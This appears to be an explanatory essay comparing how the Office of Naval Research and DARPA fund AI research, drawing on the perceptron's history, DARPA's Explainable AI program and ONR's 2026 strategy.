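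Headlines about the Pentagon's AI budget are even less helpful. The largest autonomy item in the 2027 request is $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 25 times the Pentagon's entire request for basic research. It is also in category 6.4, and nearly all of it depends on a separate reconciliation law. A professor studying how robots share uncertain information would receive little or none of it.

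### What an ONR award number means

Another approach is to search AI papers for acknowledgments of ONR support. ONR award numbers usually begin with N00014, so a computer can find them easily. But the number identifies the office that issued the award, which is not always the office that supplied the money or chose the research.

ONR administers some awards for other parts of the Pentagon. ONR and the Army Research Laboratory run a Department of War program for historically Black colleges and tribal colleges on behalf of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In the early 1980s, DARPA also funded research at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory through an ONR contract, according to the lab's memos. A search for the contract number alone would wrongly count that research as ONR-funded.

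The wording of an acknowledgment sometimes shows who funded the work, since many authors name both the sponsor and the office that handled the award. An ONR award number alone is good evidence that ONR administered the award, but weaker evidence that an ONR program officer picked the project. Adding up papers would not give a dollar total in any case, because one grant can support a dozen papers and one paper can acknowledge several grants.

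## ONR's standing portfolios and DARPA's time-limited programs

An ONR program officer and a DARPA program manager can both fund a professor's AI research, but they choose projects differently. The ONR program officer oversees a field, such as machine learning, and picks from the ideas that researchers bring. The DARPA program manager, a scientist or engineer on a fixed term, starts with a technical goal, designs a program to reach it, and pays teams to work on its parts.

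| | ONR standing portfolio | DARPA program |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Usually the researcher, within the officer's field | The program manager |
| How long the money lasts | A few years per award, with the chance of another | A fixed period, split into phases |
| How progress is judged | Yearly reports, review meetings and sometimes outside peer reviewers | Milestones and tests tied to the program's goal |
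| What ends the work | The officer stops funding it, or the budget shrinks | The end date, or a decision not to fund the next phase |

Both agencies make exceptions. For instance, ONR and its Army and Air Force counterparts choose the topics for MURI team grants, and DARPA has its own awards for young professors.

### Explainable AI at DARPA

By the mid-2010s, the most accurate machine learning systems were often the hardest to understand. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) invited proposals for systems that could explain their decisions to the people who depend on them, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

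DARPA ruled out proposals that would mainly make small improvements to existing methods. It also did not want work on related topics, such as theory of mind (how people work out what others believe), unless that work helped explain machine learning to users.

DARPA's explainable AI program ran for four years from May 2017. DARPA planned for teams to spend 18 months demonstrating their systems on problems they had chosen, then 30 months being tested on common problems. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). The Naval Research Laboratory, which is part of ONR, was the independent evaluator.

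DARPA supervised the teams closely, requiring them to send monthly reports on progress and spending, attend six program reviews, host a DARPA visit at least once a year and hand over their source code. It offered contracts and cooperative agreements but no grants. Even so, it expected teams could meet the goals through fundamental research and did not plan to restrict publication of that work.

The evaluator's design for the first phase compared four conditions. People did a task with an AI system that gave full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with a standard system that could not produce explanations. Researchers measured users' satisfaction, how well they understood the system and did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

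One team, led by Charles River Analytics, tested its explanations in a small custom game built in StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Players did the task alone, then with an AI helper, then with the helper after seeing explanations of its behavior. They could choose when to use the helper, which gave them a strong reason to learn its weaknesses, according to *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). Because the explanations came last, any improvement at that stage might have come from practice. A comparison group that played equally long without explanations would help separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice.

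Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, report that DARPA dropped the program's common test problems because it learned more from a variety of tasks. The psychology team had promised a computational model to predict which explanations would work, but this proved too ambitious and the team produced descriptive models instead. About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, most of them online without supervision. The researchers also found some evidence that training a system to produce explanations could improve its performance, although DARPA had initially assumed that explainability usually reduces accuracy.

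Gunning and colleagues were judging their own work, since they included both of the program's managers and the head of its evaluation team. Their account of what failed is more convincing than their claim that the program stimulated the whole field. They wrote that much work remained, especially on measuring whether an explanation helps. But the program ended in 2021, and researchers who wanted to continue had to find another sponsor. It left a public collection of code, papers and lessons.

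### Rosenblatt's perceptron

ONR's support for the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt lasted much longer and covered far more subjects. In the late 1950s his group at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo built the Mark I perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple images. It had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Each output unit multiplied the signals it received by adjustable weights, added the results, and fired if the total reached a threshold.

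The machine learned by adjusting its weights after each mistake. It raised the weights on an output unit's active inputs if the unit failed to fire when it should have, and lowered them if the unit fired when it shouldn't have. Each weight changed by η(t − o)v, where t is the correct output, o is the actual output, v is the input and η sets the size of the step. Motors turned adjustable resistors to store the weights, and the machine filled a room.

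ONR was the main sponsor of Rosenblatt's perceptron research. According to Rosenblatt (1962), ONR's Information Systems Branch began supporting the work in Buffalo in July 1957 and a second program at Cornell University in Ithaca in September 1959. An Air Force center in Rome, New York, helped develop the Mark I perceptron, and the Atomic Energy Commission provided computer time at New York University.

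ONR also paid for related mathematics elsewhere. Rosenblatt had shown that if a perceptron could perform a sorting task at all, the correction rule would find suitable weights in a finite number of steps. Novikoff's *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963), written at the Stanford Research Institute under a separate ONR contract, gave a short proof of this. In the now standard form of the argument, k corrections move the weights toward a correct solution by an amount at least proportional to k, but their overall length grows at most in proportion to the square root of k. Progress in one direction can't exceed the overall length, so the corrections must eventually stop.

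Cornell's program in Ithaca is a good example of the university work that a standing portfolio can support. Its final report to ONR, *Cognitive Systems Research Program* (1971), covers 1959 to 1970 and lists 12 doctoral theses. The National Science Foundation and, for one year, the National Institutes of Health also contributed funding. Researchers proved theorems about perceptrons, simulated neural networks and built a machine that could tell spoken syllables apart. They also studied memory in cats, tested brain extracts from trained rats and looked for better ways to detect faint laser signals. DARPA would have rejected much of this work as off topic under rules like those of its XAI program.

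ONR paid for the Ithaca program through a contract, so a grant was not essential to that freedom. The sponsor's willingness to let the research subject change mattered more.

Rosenblatt's perceptron research also needed a sponsor willing to put up with criticism. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the perceptron funding at ONR, recalled to Olazaran (1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*) that many people at MIT disparaged both the work and ONR's support for it. Many of the critics favored symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In 1969 two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published a book on what perceptrons could not do. Papert later acknowledged that part of their motive was to stop neural networks from absorbing money and research effort.

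The book's proofs applied to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights, but many researchers took them as conclusive evidence against neural networks in general. Olazaran argues that they did so largely because symbolic AI already had strong institutions, including laboratories funded by DARPA (then called ARPA). Olazaran starts from the assumption that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so he was likely to favor an institutional explanation. Researchers also faced a real technical obstacle, because they had no good general way to train networks with several adjustable layers.

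The Navy's support also had limits. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) reports that in March 1963 the head of the CIA's photo-interpretation center wrote a memo alluding to the Navy's withdrawal of perceptron funding. ONR continued to support the Ithaca group until 1970, so the Navy may have stopped funding work on the Buffalo machine but not the university research.

The CIA center spent about three years exploring whether perceptrons could help it search aerial and satellite photographs. Its staff found that perceptrons needed images at a standard scale and angle, and in 1966 the center switched to other methods. O'Connor argues that a practical perceptron needed faster computers, more training images and more storage, and that some of these were not available until the 21st century.

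The perceptron is good evidence that ONR could support an unpopular idea for more than a decade. It is much weaker evidence that ONR picked ideas well, because people remember it for what neural networks later became. A fair test would include the other projects ONR funded in those years, some of which, like the work on rat brain extracts, produced little. It is also hard to say how much the field would have lost without ONR, because Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford published a similar learning rule in 1960, and Widrow said the two groups had worked independently.

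### Neural networks in the 1980s

Neural networks became popular again in the mid-1980s, when researchers showed that back-propagation could train networks with several adjustable layers. The method works backward from the output error to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Olazaran credits the Parallel Distributed Processing group, a circle of psychologists and computer scientists, with a key role in the revival, and treats the revival as a sign that the earlier dispute over neural networks had been more open than its official history suggested.

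David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known paper on back-propagation in *Nature* in 1986, and they thanked ONR and the System Development Foundation, a private funder, for financial support. They did not specify how much each gave or which part of the work it paid for. Other researchers had found versions of the method earlier, so the idea did not depend on these two sponsors.

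ONR paid for important neural-network research in two periods, but these two cases don't show whether it had a continuous plan over the 30 years they span. The Ithaca program's final report stops in 1970, Rosenblatt died in 1971, and a different group did the work in the 1980s.

### The argument for a funder of basic research

Someone who wants the Pentagon to keep an office like ONR could argue as follows:

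1. Some valuable research has no foreseeable use.
2. Programs with fixed goals tend to pass it over.
3. An officer with a standing portfolio can fund it.

The Pentagon therefore needs standing portfolios as well as programs like DARPA's.

The premise that some research has no foreseeable use is plausible for science in general but harder to apply to AI today. Companies lead much of the field, and almost any advance in machine learning has an obvious commercial use. Even the perceptron had a foreseeable use, since a Buffalo researcher was giving a talk on photo interpretation by 1961, though nobody could foresee how long that use would take to develop. A stronger version of the premise is that some research becomes useful too late for a sponsor with a deadline, and perhaps for a company that needs to profit from it.

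DARPA also funds a good deal of basic research. Its XAI program paid for a review of psychological theories as well as software. Nor has the agency always confined itself to short projects. In the 1960s, its money helped make MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon into lasting centers of symbolic AI.

Deadlines also have advantages. The XAI psychology team learned within four years that its computational model was not feasible, while a team on renewable grants might have taken longer. Fixed goals are a more serious problem for research whose question changes, as it did in Ithaca. A DARPA program manager can revise a plan, as the XAI managers did, but a team that moved from neural networks to the memory of cats would have had to leave the program.

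The perceptron shows that an ONR program officer can back a long and disputed line of work, but not how often officers do so. ONR also wants research to be relevant to the Navy, and officers who are free to support odd ideas are also free to refuse them. The Naval Research Laboratory has even less freedom. Its commanding officer, Captain Randy Cruz, said in April 2026 that about 80% of the laboratory's $1.5 billion in revolving funds pays for work on problems that others have asked it to solve.

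Even if all three premises hold, the National Science Foundation could do the same job without asking for military relevance. Its reliance on outside reviewers might make it less willing to back an idea that leading academics dislike, but it helped pay for Rosenblatt's group in Ithaca, which suggests that this is not always true.

The better argument for ONR is that researchers benefit from having several funders that judge proposals differently. A professor whose idea fails with a review panel can take it to a program officer, and one whose idea doesn't fit a DARPA program can try either a panel or a program officer. This argument holds even if ONR's judgment is no better than other funders', as long as ONR keeps judging differently, and the office changed its rules in 2026.

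### ONR's 2026 strategy

The strategy that the Office of Naval Research released in July 2026 makes the office more like DARPA. ONR will explain the naval relevance of every program and name a "credible transition path", a route by which the results could reach sailors and Marines. It will also connect each research area to its effects on the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A working prototype will no longer be enough to count as success, which will require equipment in use that gives the Navy an advantage.

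ONR will concentrate on what it calls "Only ONR" problems, which need a large technical advance and are highly specific to the Navy. Problems that have a large outside market or need only modest improvement generally go to other Navy and Pentagon organizations. ONR says it will drop projects that don't fit.

Rachel Riley, the Chief of Naval Research, introduces the strategy by criticizing "peanut butter spreading", the habit of putting a little money into many places. Riley wants fewer, better-informed bets, some of them large. This makes sense for a prototype ship but is less obviously right for early research, where small grants to many people are a cheap way to find out which ideas are promising. For example, it would have been hard for ONR to justify large bets on neural networks when it first funded them.

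Other parts of the strategy protect the older model. ONR defines "Only ONR" problems broadly in basic research, because such work rarely offers returns that interest investors, and narrows the definition as projects become more applied. It will also write 15-year plans for each of its 11 focus areas. Those plans will cover almost four times the length of the XAI program, though the perceptron took several times 15 years to become practical.

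The new rules could also be easy to satisfy with a general statement. In the earlier example of the robot boats, the professor might meet both the relevance and transition requirements by saying that a theorem about combining uncertain reports would help the Navy track ships. If ONR accepts statements like this, program officers will keep most of their freedom. If it demands a named customer and a delivery date, they will have to reject the kind of work that basic research money is meant to fund. The strategy doesn't specify which ONR will do, but it puts a senior scientist in charge of setting priorities in each focus area, which probably leaves individual program officers with less say.

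According to DefenseScoop's *ONR launching 'research by AI' initiative* (2026), ONR also plans to give program officers AI assistants that would look for new researchers, summarize results and handle routine paperwork. With more time, officers could take more chances on researchers they don't know. But an assistant that ranks ideas by their fit with the strategy could make the portfolio more uniform.

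Money will also affect these choices. Defense One's *Navy scientists seek tech breakthroughs in areas that companies ignore* (2026) links Riley's priorities to the administration's decision to spend less on basic military research and more on applied work. But the 2027 request for the Navy would cut applied research by a larger percentage than basic research, so ONR could find it hard to protect early research by moving projects into the applied category.

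### Riley's case for explainable AI

Riley gave explainable AI as an example of work that the market will not do. A false answer from a commercial chatbot may do little harm, but one from a military system could kill people. Defense One reports that a growing body of research finds such errors inescapable in commercial language models. Riley said that people who trust an autonomous system with American lives need full confidence in what it does, and that this often means "looking inside the black box". That takes more effort at the start, and companies may see no immediate reason to pay for it.

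The claim is too broad. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies employ researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. They have commercial reasons to, because a company that understands its model can more easily find faults and reassure customers. Hospitals, banks and airlines also lose a great deal when a system makes a serious mistake, so the military is not the only possible buyer of AI that people can check.

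DARPA's XAI program also aimed to help analysts and operators decide when to trust a machine, which is very close to what Riley describes, and ONR's own laboratory evaluated the program. Explainable AI therefore does poorly on ONR's test of naval uniqueness, at least as a general subject. It could still qualify as basic research, where ONR applies the test loosely.

A narrower version of Riley's case is more persuasive. Company interpretability research mainly helps specialists examine a model, often with plenty of time and full access to its internals. A watch officer on a ship may have seconds to decide whether a sonar contact is a submarine, and needs to know whether the system is reliable in those waters. The StarCraft II researchers found that explaining a very technical system to users is difficult, and is a different task from explaining it to developers.

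Companies have little reason to run that kind of study, because the data are often classified and there are few customers. ONR could pay for it and test whether explanations help crews reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones. An explanation that only made a crew more confident would be dangerous if the system still made mistakes.
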